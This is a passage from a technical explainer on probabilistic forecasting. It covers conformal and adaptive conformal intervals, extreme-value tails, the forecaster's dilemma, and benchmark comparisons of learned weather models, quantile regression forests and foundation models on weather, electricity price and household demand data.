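where 1 − α is the stated level. The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases, so a forecaster with one particular calibration set can be lucky or unlucky. With 99 errors, the long-run coverage of the resulting intervals varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 errors, it varies by about 1 point.

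The 90% coverage guarantee does not apply to each kind of case separately. Split conformal intervals all have the same width, so, like the baker's out-of-bag intervals, they can be too wide on weekdays and too narrow at weekends.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues address this by starting from a model that already gives wider intervals for less predictable cases, such as a QRF. In place of the error, they record how far each calibration outcome fell outside its interval:

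score = max(lower end − outcome, outcome − upper end)

If the QRF's interval for a day was 440 to 560 bagels and the baker sold 575, the score is 15. If the baker sold 550, the score is −10, because 550 is inside the interval and 10 from the nearer end. The forecaster sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest of 99, as before, then moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. If the amount is 12, a quiet Tuesday's interval of 440–560 becomes 428–572 and an unpredictable Saturday's 380–720 becomes 368–732. If the amount is negative, the intervals shrink.

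Romano and colleagues compared this method with others on 11 datasets, randomly dividing each one 20 times. The widths in the table are relative to the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, split conformal | 90.0% | 2.24 |
| Random forest, split conformal with errors scaled by estimated spread | 90.0% | 1.82 |
| QRF, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
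| QRF, conformalized | 90.3% | 1.41 |
| Neural network quantiles, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Neural network quantiles, conformalized | 90.1% | 1.40 |

Much of the QRF's large gain probably comes from tuning. Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the quantile levels for the conformalized forest, but fixed those of the uncorrected forest at 0.05 and 0.95. Tuning on the training set does not affect the guarantee, because the calibration step corrects any intervals the tuned forest produces.

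The method controls the total share of misses, but they could all be on one side. Correcting each end separately guarantees that at most 5% of outcomes miss on each side, and it widened the conformalized forest's intervals from 1.41 to 1.57. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) found that Romano and colleagues' method typically gave narrower intervals than a rival way of combining quantile regression and conformal prediction.

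The guarantee still holds only on average. The correction changes every interval by the same number of bagels, so if the QRF underestimates uncertainty on weekends in particular, the weekend intervals will still be too narrow.

### When conditions change

The cases in a time series are rarely exchangeable. Suppose the baker calibrates on a period when errors have a standard deviation of 80 bagels, giving 90% intervals of about 132 bagels either side of the forecast. If a new competitor then makes demand more erratic and doubles the standard deviation, those intervals will contain only 59% of outcomes. EMOS and PIT recalibration would fail in the same way, because every correction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

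Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose adjusting the intervals after every outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), keeps a working miss rate αₜ and updates it each time:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate of 10%, and errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 10.05%, which narrows the next interval slightly. Nine hits offset one miss, so the working rate is steady only when 10% of intervals miss.

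Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of 12 stocks. A version with a fixed miss rate sometimes failed badly, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over rolling two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, forecasting Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties in order of time zone. The fixed version's coverage dropped when the count moved to a new time zone, while ACI's stayed near 90%.

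### What long-run coverage does not guarantee

ACI's guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value of the working rate. For γ = 0.005 and a start at 10%, the limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts but 36 points after 500. In practice ACI usually does much better than this worst case. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over the stream as a weaker guarantee than the one under exchangeability. A forecaster could even satisfy it by issuing an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

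ACI can produce infinite intervals. If the working miss rate falls below zero, the interval must never miss, so it has to be infinitely wide. With γ = 0.005, this takes 23 misses in a row. With γ = 0.05, it takes only three, and the next seven intervals are then infinitely wide. A large step size γ therefore lets ACI react quickly to change but makes the widths erratic.

Another adjustment is meant for cases where the mix of situations has changed but outcomes in each situation behave as before. The forecaster weights each past error by how much more or less common its situation has become. If the new case resembles few of the calibration cases, it can carry more than 10% of the total weight, which makes the 90% interval infinite. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026), which tests such weighting on forecasts of physical systems, includes settings where every interval was infinite.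 An infinite interval correctly shows that the calibration data can't support a 90% claim, but it is useless for planning.

Very tight control of long-run coverage also makes individual intervals less accurate when conditions are stable. Even if every 90% interval has exactly the right width, the number of misses in 1,000 forecasts varies by chance around 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A method that holds the count closer to 100 has to make some intervals too wide or too narrow to offset this chance variation. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can guarantee a long-run coverage error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, without slowing the rate at which its day-to-day coverage improves. Any faster guarantee makes day-to-day coverage worse.

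ACI with a fixed step guarantees that its coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but its coverage keeps fluctuating even when nothing changes. Gui and colleagues instead use ordinary split conformal prediction and override it only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

### Coverage and width in recent tests

If the forecasting model is out of date, widening the intervals doesn't fix the underlying problem. Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, compared four methods on seven data streams. Two used a regression that weights all past data equally, and two used one that gradually forgets old data. The methods also set the interval width in different ways, including a tracker that, like ACI, widens intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit. The table gives the coverage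 of 90% intervals on two simulated streams.

| Regression | Interval width based on | Abrupt changes | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights all data equally | All past errors equally | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Weights all data equally | Mostly recent errors | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Forgets old data | Mostly recent errors | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Forgets old data | Tracker | 87.6% | 89.2% |

Emphasising recent errors almost restored coverage for the regression that gives old data full weight, but after abrupt changes its intervals were 72% wider than those of a slow, exact benchmark. The intervals of the regression that gives old data less weight were only about 1% wider than the benchmark's. The tracker covered too few outcomes after abrupt changes because it adjusts in small steps. On 731 days of real bicycle-hire data with a strong trend, the tracker covered only 77.3% of outcomes, and even the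 benchmark covered only 86.7%.

Simple methods can be enough when drift is mild. The *pyconformal* package applies split conformal prediction separately to each forecast horizon and recalibrates at every step on all the errors known so far. This reached 90% coverage on three real series. AcMCP, an adaptive method, also reached it, but its intervals were 1.6 to 3 times as wide. These results come from the package's own tests, but *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a benchmark of eight methods, also found that multi-step split conformal prediction gave the best balance of coverage and width. In that benchmark, ACI and AcMCP also reached the 90% target, while three other methods fell short.

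Intervals can have good coverage overall but poor coverage in some periods. In tests on data for New South Wales, *conformalForecast* (2026) reports that coverage was close to 90% over the whole sample but fluctuated appreciably over rolling windows of 100 forecasts. Some fluctuation is expected by chance, since even with perfect 90% intervals, coverage over 100 independent forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

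### How much of the past to use

Every correction needs a record of past forecasts, and the forecaster must decide how far back to go. The long-run coverage of a 90% split conformal interval based on 40 errors is typically off by 4 or 5 percentage points through chance alone, compared with about 1.5 points for 400 errors. But if errors have grown by 20% since most of those 400 cases, the intervals cover only about 83% of new outcomes. *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025) notes that small windows of past data suit abrupt changes and large windows suit gradual ones.

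Gneiting and colleagues tried training windows of 19 to 62 days for their EMOS forecasts of pressure. The CRPS fell sharply as the window grew to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then slowly rose, presumably because the weather model's biases change with the seasons. Their data covered less than six months, so they could not test the remedy of adding data from the same season in earlier years.

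Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared training schemes for correcting temperature forecasts at 15 weather stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. One scheme used a 40-day window, another added the 81 days around the same date in each earlier year, and a third fitted a single model to all the years, with coefficients that change smoothly through the seasons. The schemes with several years of data gave better forecasts in plains, foothills and mountains, and typically did so even after ECMWF had changed the resolution of its ensemble. With only 40 days of data, the coefficients could jump unrealistically over time, and this noise reduced accuracy more than the slower adaptation of the longer records did.

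## Can these methods forecast an outcome larger than any on record?

New records occur more often than people tend to expect. If 50 past yearly maximum temperatures and next year's are exchangeable, each of the 51 is equally likely to be the highest, so next year has about a 2% chance of setting a record. Under the same assumption, the chance that at least one of the next ten years beats the old record is 10/60, or about 17%.

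A rising trend makes new records more likely. Suppose yearly maximum temperatures follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for maxima, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 °C, and the distribution shifts upward by 0.05 °C a year. After 50 years, the chance that the next year sets a record is 5.3%. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that hot records over land now fall several times as often as they would in a stable climate.

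### How far each method reaches beyond the record

A quantile regression forest (QRF) only reweights past outcomes, so if the highest temperature in its training data is 40 °C, it assigns zero probability to 41 °C, even on a day when every predictor points to extreme heat. Adding the year as a predictor shifts weight towards recent, warmer years but does not raise this limit.

Forecasters can partly avoid this by using the forest to forecast the errors of another model. If a weather model forecasts 41 °C and its past errors on similar days ran from −2 to +3 degrees, the combined forecast covers 39 to 44 °C. The combined forecast can therefore include temperatures above the record, although the forest still can't forecast an error larger than any on record.

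Conformal prediction has a similar limit, since 99 calibration errors can support a 99% interval at most.

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) with normal curves gives some probability to every value, but how much depends largely on the forecaster's choice of curve. Suppose the baker's forecast has a mean of 500 bagels and a standard deviation of 80, so 820 bagels is four standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal curve, demand exceeds 820 on about one day in 31,600, or once in 87 years. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has heavier tails. When it is scaled to the same standard deviation, demand exceeds 820 on about one day in 416.

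Ordinary calibration checks would hardly reveal the difference. If demand followed the heavy-tailed curve, the normal forecast's 90% intervals would contain 92% of outcomes, so they would look slightly cautious. But the forecast's probability of selling more than 820 bagels would be too low by a factor of 76.

Mixing models helps if one of them has a heavy tail. Giving the heavy-tailed curve 5% of the weight makes demand above 820 nearly five times as likely as under the normal curve alone. However, BMA weights the models by how well they fit all the data, nearly all of which come from ordinary days. The gamma distribution, the usual curve for rain, has a tail that shrinks exponentially, but Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017) warn in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* that the tail for heavy rain over a few hours may shrink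 more slowly.

A simulation can produce unprecedented events if its mechanism still holds in the new conditions. The equations of a physics-based weather model apply at 41 °C as they do at 39 °C. Even a simulation that only reuses past shocks can produce a record outcome by combining them. If an economy's worst year on record was a 6% fall, a simulation that draws past years at random will sometimes draw that year twice in a row, for a two-year fall of 11.6%. It will never produce a one-year fall of more than 6%, and running it more times will not add a kind of crisis that the model leaves out.

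### Adding a tail from extreme value theory

Extreme value theory provides a way to extrapolate beyond the data. For most common distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. The chance that an outcome already above the threshold exceeds it by more than x is

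(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail shrinks. A positive shape gives a heavy tail, zero gives an exponential one, and a negative shape gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum.

If τ₀ is the probability level of the threshold, the quantile at a higher level τ is

Q(τ) = Q(τ₀) + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ)/(1 − τ₀))^(−ξ) − 1]

Suppose the 0.8 quantile of a day's rain is 10 mm and the scale parameter is 5 mm. The table gives the higher quantiles, in millimetres, for four values of the shape parameter.

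| Shape ξ | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile | 0.9999 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (maximum of 35 mm) | 21 | 26 | 30 |
| 0 | 25 | 36 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 57 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 39 | 102 | 259 |

The shape parameter has little effect on the 0.99 quantile but a large effect on the 0.9999 quantile, and it is hard to estimate. If the shape is 0.2, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 with 400 excesses and about 0.19 with 40. With 40 excesses, we could hardly tell a shape of 0 from one of 0.4.

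The method in *Extremal Random Forests* fits this tail separately for each new case:

1. Fit a generalized random forest and estimate the 0.8 quantile for every past case, given its predictors.
2. Keep the cases whose outcome was above their own 0.8 quantile, and record the excess.
3. Weight the excesses by how closely the forest matches their cases to the new one, and find the scale and shape that make the weighted excesses most probable.
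4. Put the new case's 0.8 quantile, scale and shape into the formula above.

The third step can also include a penalty that pulls each case's shape parameter towards a common value, because otherwise small changes in the forest's weights would make the extreme quantiles change sharply.

In a simulation with 2,000 cases and ten predictors, only one of which mattered, all the methods estimated the 0.8 quantile about equally well. At the 0.9995 quantile, which only about one of the 2,000 cases should exceed, the ordinary QRF and the generalized forest did far worse than the extremal forest. A boosting method that also fits generalized Pareto tails did about as well as the extremal forest. The methods drew closer together when the simulated tails became very heavy, because the problem became hard for all of them.

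The second test used the weekly wages of US men in the 1980 census. Each forest learned from about 3,250 men and forecast the wages of about 29,000 others. The generalized forest was accurate at the 0.9 quantile but quickly lost accuracy at higher quantiles, while the extremal forest performed almost as well as the true quantiles would have.

If the threshold is too low, the generalized Pareto curve may fit badly, and if it is too high, few excesses remain. With 2,000 cases, a threshold at the 0.8 quantile leaves 400 excesses and one at the 0.98 quantile leaves 40. Changing the threshold made little difference in the extremal forest's simulations, but the best choice depends on the data. The proof that the method is consistent assumes that the excesses follow the generalized Pareto distribution exactly, so it does not account for error caused by a badly chosen threshold.

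Taillardat and colleagues avoid the threshold by using an extended generalized Pareto distribution, which describes light and heavy rain with one smooth curve and has a fourth parameter for the chance of no rain. After running the forest as usual, they compute three weighted averages of its estimated quantiles and use them to solve for the scale, the shape and a parameter that governs light rain. The forest's weights on dry cases give the chance of no rain.

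They tested this on four years of six-hour rainfall at 87 French weather stations, starting from the ensemble forecasts of Météo-France, the national weather service. The added tail lowered the CRPS of the QRF from 0.421 to 0.414. It lowered that of a generalized forest only from 0.4134 to 0.4127, a change well within the estimation error of about 0.006. The benefit was clearer for warnings of more than 15 mm, where the forests with added tails better balanced hits and false alarms. Météo-France has since adopted QRF with the extended tail for its operational rainfall forecasts, according to *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024).

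In the simulations for the extremal forest, the threshold-free method extrapolated poorly. It fits one curve to the whole distribution, so ordinary outcomes influence the tail. The simulations probably also put it at a disadvantage, because half the outcomes were negative and the curve is meant for positive amounts.

*Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) describes another method, which divides the data into blocks, such as years, and models the largest value in each. All these methods assume that the largest events come from the same process as the moderately large ones. If most heavy rain in a region comes from thunderstorms but the worst comes from rare hurricanes, data from the thunderstorms are little help in estimating the tail.

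### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, and other cases to show what goes wrong when people judge forecasts only after extreme events. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public before the earthquake. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

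Suppose a river is high on 100 of 1,000 days, each high day has a 10% chance of a flood, and ten floods happen. A careful forecaster gives a 10% chance on the high days and zero on the others, while an alarmist gives a 100% chance every day. On the ten flood days, the careful forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 and the alarmist's is a perfect 0. Over all 1,000 days, the careful forecaster scores 0.009 and the alarmist 0.99.

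Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal for full distributions. In their simulation, the outcome has a long-run variance of 1, and the ideal forecaster can predict a third of that variance. The extremist's forecast is the ideal one shifted up by 2.5. The table shows each forecaster's CRPS on all outcomes and on the highest 5%, and a threshold-weighted CRPS on all outcomes.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
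|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has the worst CRPS overall but the best on the highest outcomes, and the same reversal occurs with the log score. A forecaster who expects to be scored only above some threshold does best by taking the distribution they believe in, deleting everything below the threshold and scaling up the rest. The extremist's advantage on the highest outcomes is largest when outcomes are hard to predict, and it disappears if the ideal forecaster can predict nearly all the variation.

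Sorting cases by the forecast avoids the problem. Examining all the days with a high forecast chance of flooding is fair, because they include the false alarms.

### Scores and checks for the tail

The threshold-weighted CRPS covers every case but counts only the part of the distribution above a threshold r, which the forecaster fixes in advance:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, taken over z above r

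Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a forecast of 41 °C, a standard deviation of 1 °C and a previous record of 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score is 1.45, almost the same as the ordinary CRPS. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0.60, compared with 2.44 for the ordinary CRPS. Any outcome at or below 40 °C gives the same 0.60, which is the penalty for forecasting a probable record that did not happen. A forecast with almost no probability above 40 °C would score close to zero on such a day.

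This score is proper, and it ranks the extremist last in the table above. But it barely separates the ideal forecaster (0.018) from climatology (0.019), because outcomes above the threshold are rare and hard to predict. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones for identifying which of two forecasts was right, and the ordinary log score was often better.

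No proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, a theoretical limit that *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) extends from earlier work. Changing a distribution only above a level that outcomes reach once in ten million cases gives it a completely different tail but hardly changes its expected score.

Allen and colleagues therefore propose checking the calibration of the tail directly, in two parts:

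- **Occurrence.** Divide the number of outcomes above a high threshold by the number the forecasts implied. If the baker's forecast gives a 10.6% chance of selling more than 600 bagels on each of 200 days, about 21 such days should occur. If 30 occur, the ratio is 1.4 and the forecasts understate the risk.
- **Severity.** For each outcome above the threshold t, calculate (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)). This is a probability integral transform (PIT) value for the tail alone. For sales of 640 bagels, it is 0.62. Over many such outcomes, the values should be uniform.

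Both parts are necessary because a forecast can give the right number of extreme outcomes but the wrong sizes, or the reverse. Climatology can pass both checks, just as it passes the ordinary PIT check. The threshold must be high enough to isolate the tail but low enough to leave a usable number of cases. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the score that a model minimises in training.

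### Do learned weather models forecast records as well as physical ones?

Machine-learned weather models train on a few decades of past weather, so their forecasts of unprecedented conditions are open to doubt. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model, with GraphCast and two other learned models that forecast a single value. The comparison covers every local temperature or wind record in 2018 and 2020, including 162,751 heat records in 2020.

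HRES, a physics-based weather model, had smaller errors than the learned models on hot, cold and wind records at almost every forecast range. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

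Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that a model trained on squared error forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES produces one possible outcome. Even a perfect mean forecast falls short on days chosen because they turned out extreme. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the ideal mean forecast is on average a third of the outcome, so it falls 2 short of an outcome of 3 and 4 short of an outcome of 6. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore don't prove that a model fails to extrapolate.

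Zhang and colleagues, aware of the dilemma, repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES still did better, which the selection of extreme outcomes can't explain. The choice of reference data may partly explain this. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison and found that the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, on which they trained, but larger errors when scored against HRES's own analysis. HRES predicted the size of wind records better with either reference.

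Comparing full ensembles avoids the problem of comparing a mean with a single run. Wessel and colleagues compared an operational version of GenCast and Google's WeatherNext 2, a functional generative network (FGN), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). The table covers heat records, defined as temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The first two columns of results are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last shows the range across forecasts up to five days ahead.

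| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records observed per record forecast | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble gave records too little probability, and EMOS overcorrected because its normal curve has too heavy a tail for record heat. The bagel example had the opposite problem. EMOS missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it forecast too many, which the Brier score penalises.

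These results depend on using ECMWF's analysis as the reference. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. ERA5 contains about 623,000 records for 2022 and the analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, though by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead. Even so, 50–52% of station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

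Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year, against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than the physics-based ensemble for temperature records, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat shrank to 2% to 10%. For wind, three of the four were 16% to 19% better two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

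For heat, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. The comparison is weakest for the most extreme heat, which exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations of the local monthly maxima. All four learned ensembles scored more than 50% better than the physics-based ensemble there, but only 28 such cases occurred. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often, perhaps partly because the records come from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of ECMWF's model. In the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

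The evidence for extreme cold is more direct. On the 203 cases equally far beyond the old cold record, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score was about half the physics-based ensemble's.

The best learned ensembles forecast record temperatures at least as well as ECMWF's 2022 physics-based ensemble, which has since moved to a finer grid. Neither October study tested rain or tropical cyclones, and both cover the same single year. A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data, so forecasting local records is an easier test than forecasting weather with no precedent anywhere. According to Physics World, Zhang and colleagues are now running their own tests on probabilistic models.

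## Which method does best on the same data?

No published test appears to compare Bayesian model averaging (BMA), a quantile regression forest (QRF) and a simulation ensemble on the same data. Recent comparisons include one or two of them, usually alongside simpler regressions and neural networks, and the best method varies with the data.

### British electricity prices

A daily auction sets the British price of electricity for each hour of the next day. In a November 2026 study, *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan forecast these prices for all 8,759 hours of 2025. Every model could use only what traders knew at 9:20 the morning before.

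Extreme prices are becoming more common in this market. The highest price of the year rose from £260 per megawatt-hour in 2023 to £620 in 2025, while the median stayed within a range of about £18.

The table compares climatology (past prices at the same hour) with a linear quantile regression, a standard benchmark called LEAR that relies mostly on past prices, a QRF, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. CRPS and widths are in pounds per megawatt-hour.

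| Forecast | CRPS | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Interval score | Coverage when the price exceeded £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 15.55 | 86.4% | 92.7 | 147.4 | 0% |
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82.3% | 36.8 | 67.6 | 8% |
| LEAR | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 6% |
| QRF | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% |
| LSTM | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| QRF and LSTM combined | 5.23 | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |
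| QRF, LSTM and LEAR combined | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

The QRF and the linear regression had intervals of almost the same average width, but the QRF's contained far more of the outcomes because they were wider in the hours when outcomes were harder to predict.

The LSTM's CRPS was 4.4% lower than the QRF's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). But in the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200, the QRF's intervals contained the price 37 times and the LSTM's six times. Agrawal and O'Sullivan suggest that the QRF keeps past spikes in its leaves and gives them weight again when conditions look similar, while the LSTM learned a smooth upper tail from very few examples. The highest price in 2024 was £430, and the QRF still could not have covered the first price above that because it learned only from the previous 364 days.

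A calibrated forecast need not cover 90% of these 52 hours, because the hours were selected by their outcome. About 438 hours in the year would exceed a calibrated 0.95 quantile, so a calibrated forecast could miss all 52. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed the £200 threshold before the test, but that does not remove the forecaster's dilemma. When every hour is scored, the QRF has a smaller lead in the upper tail. Its average quantile loss at the 0.95 level was 1.22, against 1.39 for the LSTM, and its interval score was about 7% better.

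Agrawal and O'Sullivan also tried to improve the LSTM's intervals with conformalized quantile regression, using errors from the previous 60 days. Coverage of the 90% intervals rose from 89.5% to 90.0%, and coverage of the 80% intervals from 77.8% to 80.1%. But the 90% intervals became 5% wider, and their interval score worsened slightly, from 51.2 to 51.7. They contained ten of the 52 prices above £200, up from six. The correction adds the same width on a calm night as on an evening when supply is tight, so it can't do much about spikes.

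Combining the models worked better. Quantile regression averaging fits a separate linear regression for each quantile level, using the models' forecasts of that quantile as inputs and choosing the coefficients that minimise the quantile loss on past forecasts. The regressions typically gave more weight to the QRF in the tails and to the LSTM in the centre, so the combination kept most of the QRF's coverage of spikes, and its intervals were about as narrow as the LSTM's. Adding LEAR, the weakest of the three on its own, lowered the CRPS by a further 1.8%.

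### Foundation models and household demand

Time-series foundation models are neural networks pretrained on a large and varied collection of time series so they can forecast new series without further training. The first Chronos model converts values into tokens, much as a language model does with words, and predicts the next tokens. TimesFM reads a series in short stretches of consecutive values.

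Another November 2026 study, *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026), tested 24 forecasting set-ups on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Each set-up made forecasts up to 30 days ahead from 48 weekly starting dates between June 2024 and June 2025. The foundation models received up to 512 days of each home's history and returned nine quantiles for each future day.

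The table gives results for the first seven days. The scaled CRPS is each home's CRPS divided by the typical past error of a forecast that repeats the previous week's values.

| Forecast | Scaled CRPS | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 0.528 | 78% | 16.7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (foundation model) | 0.529 | 81% | 17.6 |
| Average of seven models | 0.531 | 81% | 17.8 |
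| Exponential smoothing, fitted to each home | 0.543 | 82% | 18.9 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.564 | 74% | 16.7 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (deep network) | 0.564 | 79% | 18.6 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer with weather data | 0.616 | 71% | 16.6 |
| Last week's values repeated | 0.696 | 86% | 25.7 |

The foundation models came close to 80% coverage without any training on these homes. Neupane's explanation is that a home's daily use is mostly a slowly drifting level plus noise, and a network pretrained on many series learns to recognise the level and put a sensible band around it. Chronos-2 made all its forecasts in 8.5 seconds, while exponential smoothing took 4.6 minutes.

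The Temporal Fusion Transformer's 71% coverage reflects the data as much as the network. Neupane found that on 68% of dates, at least one temperature value recurred exactly on two or more other dates. These dates form three blocks of about a year each, which suggests that somebody filled gaps in the record by reusing one year's weather. The last block covers nearly all of the test period, so the network was probably using the wrong year's weather. Without weather data, the same network covered 79% of outcomes.

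XGBoost's low coverage may also be due to the small number of errors used to set its intervals. Neupane built them by split conformal prediction, with eight past errors for each home and forecast day. The 0.8 quantile of eight errors lies between the sixth and seventh smallest, and even under stable conditions a new error would fall below that point only about 73% of the time. XGBoost's intervals covered 74%.

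### Weather forecasts and the amount of data

In the wind-speed test described earlier, where both of ECMWF's raw ensembles did worse than climatology, Kocsis and Baran also compared two corrections, each fitted to the most recent 60 days. One was ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) with a normal distribution cut off at zero, and the other was quantile regression with smooth curves. With either correction, both ensembles beat climatology for up to 11 days ahead.

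EMOS had the better CRPS for the first week, though its lead was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression had flatter rank histograms and better coverage, and was more accurate at the 0.05 quantile at every range. EMOS has only four coefficients, so Kocsis and Baran could fit it to each station separately. The quantile regression has many more, so they had to pool stations into 100 groups, which they suggest is why EMOS did better.

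With more data, flexible methods did better. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (Mayer, Baran and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to correct next-day forecasts for seven Hungarian solar plants, using five years of output measured every 15 minutes. Every correction significantly improved on the raw ensemble, and neural networks that estimate quantiles directly did best. Methods that assume a particular distribution did worse, probably in part because it is hard to choose a suitable one for solar output, which cannot fall below zero or exceed the plant's capacity.

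In 2016, Taillardat and colleagues proposed correcting weather ensembles with a QRF, which can use predictors that basic EMOS leaves out. *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018) compared neural networks with EMOS and a QRF. It also tested the generalized random forest of Athey and colleagues, which did not improve the forecasts. Kocsis and Baran write that machine-learning methods usually outperform traditional statistical ones, citing systematic comparisons by Schulz and Lerch (2022) and Primo and colleagues (2026).

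A small dataset can have the opposite effect. The Iraqi record has about 1,320 training days for each of 38 homes, and none of the four deep networks that Neupane trained on it beat exponential smoothing on average.

### Predictors, drift and horizon

Extra information can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025), letting EMOS use more weather variables improved its CRPS by about 5%, and adding variables interpolated from the surrounding area improved it by about another 5%.

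Agrawal and O'Sullivan removed one group of predictors at a time and refitted the models. Without the wind forecasts, the QRF's quantile loss rose by 38% and the LSTM's by 19%. Without gas prices, the LSTM's loss rose by 20% and the QRF's by only 2%. The two models relied on different information, which helps explain why they made different errors. In Neupane's benchmark, by contrast, a survey of each home's size and appliances added almost nothing, because past consumption already reflects a home's habits.

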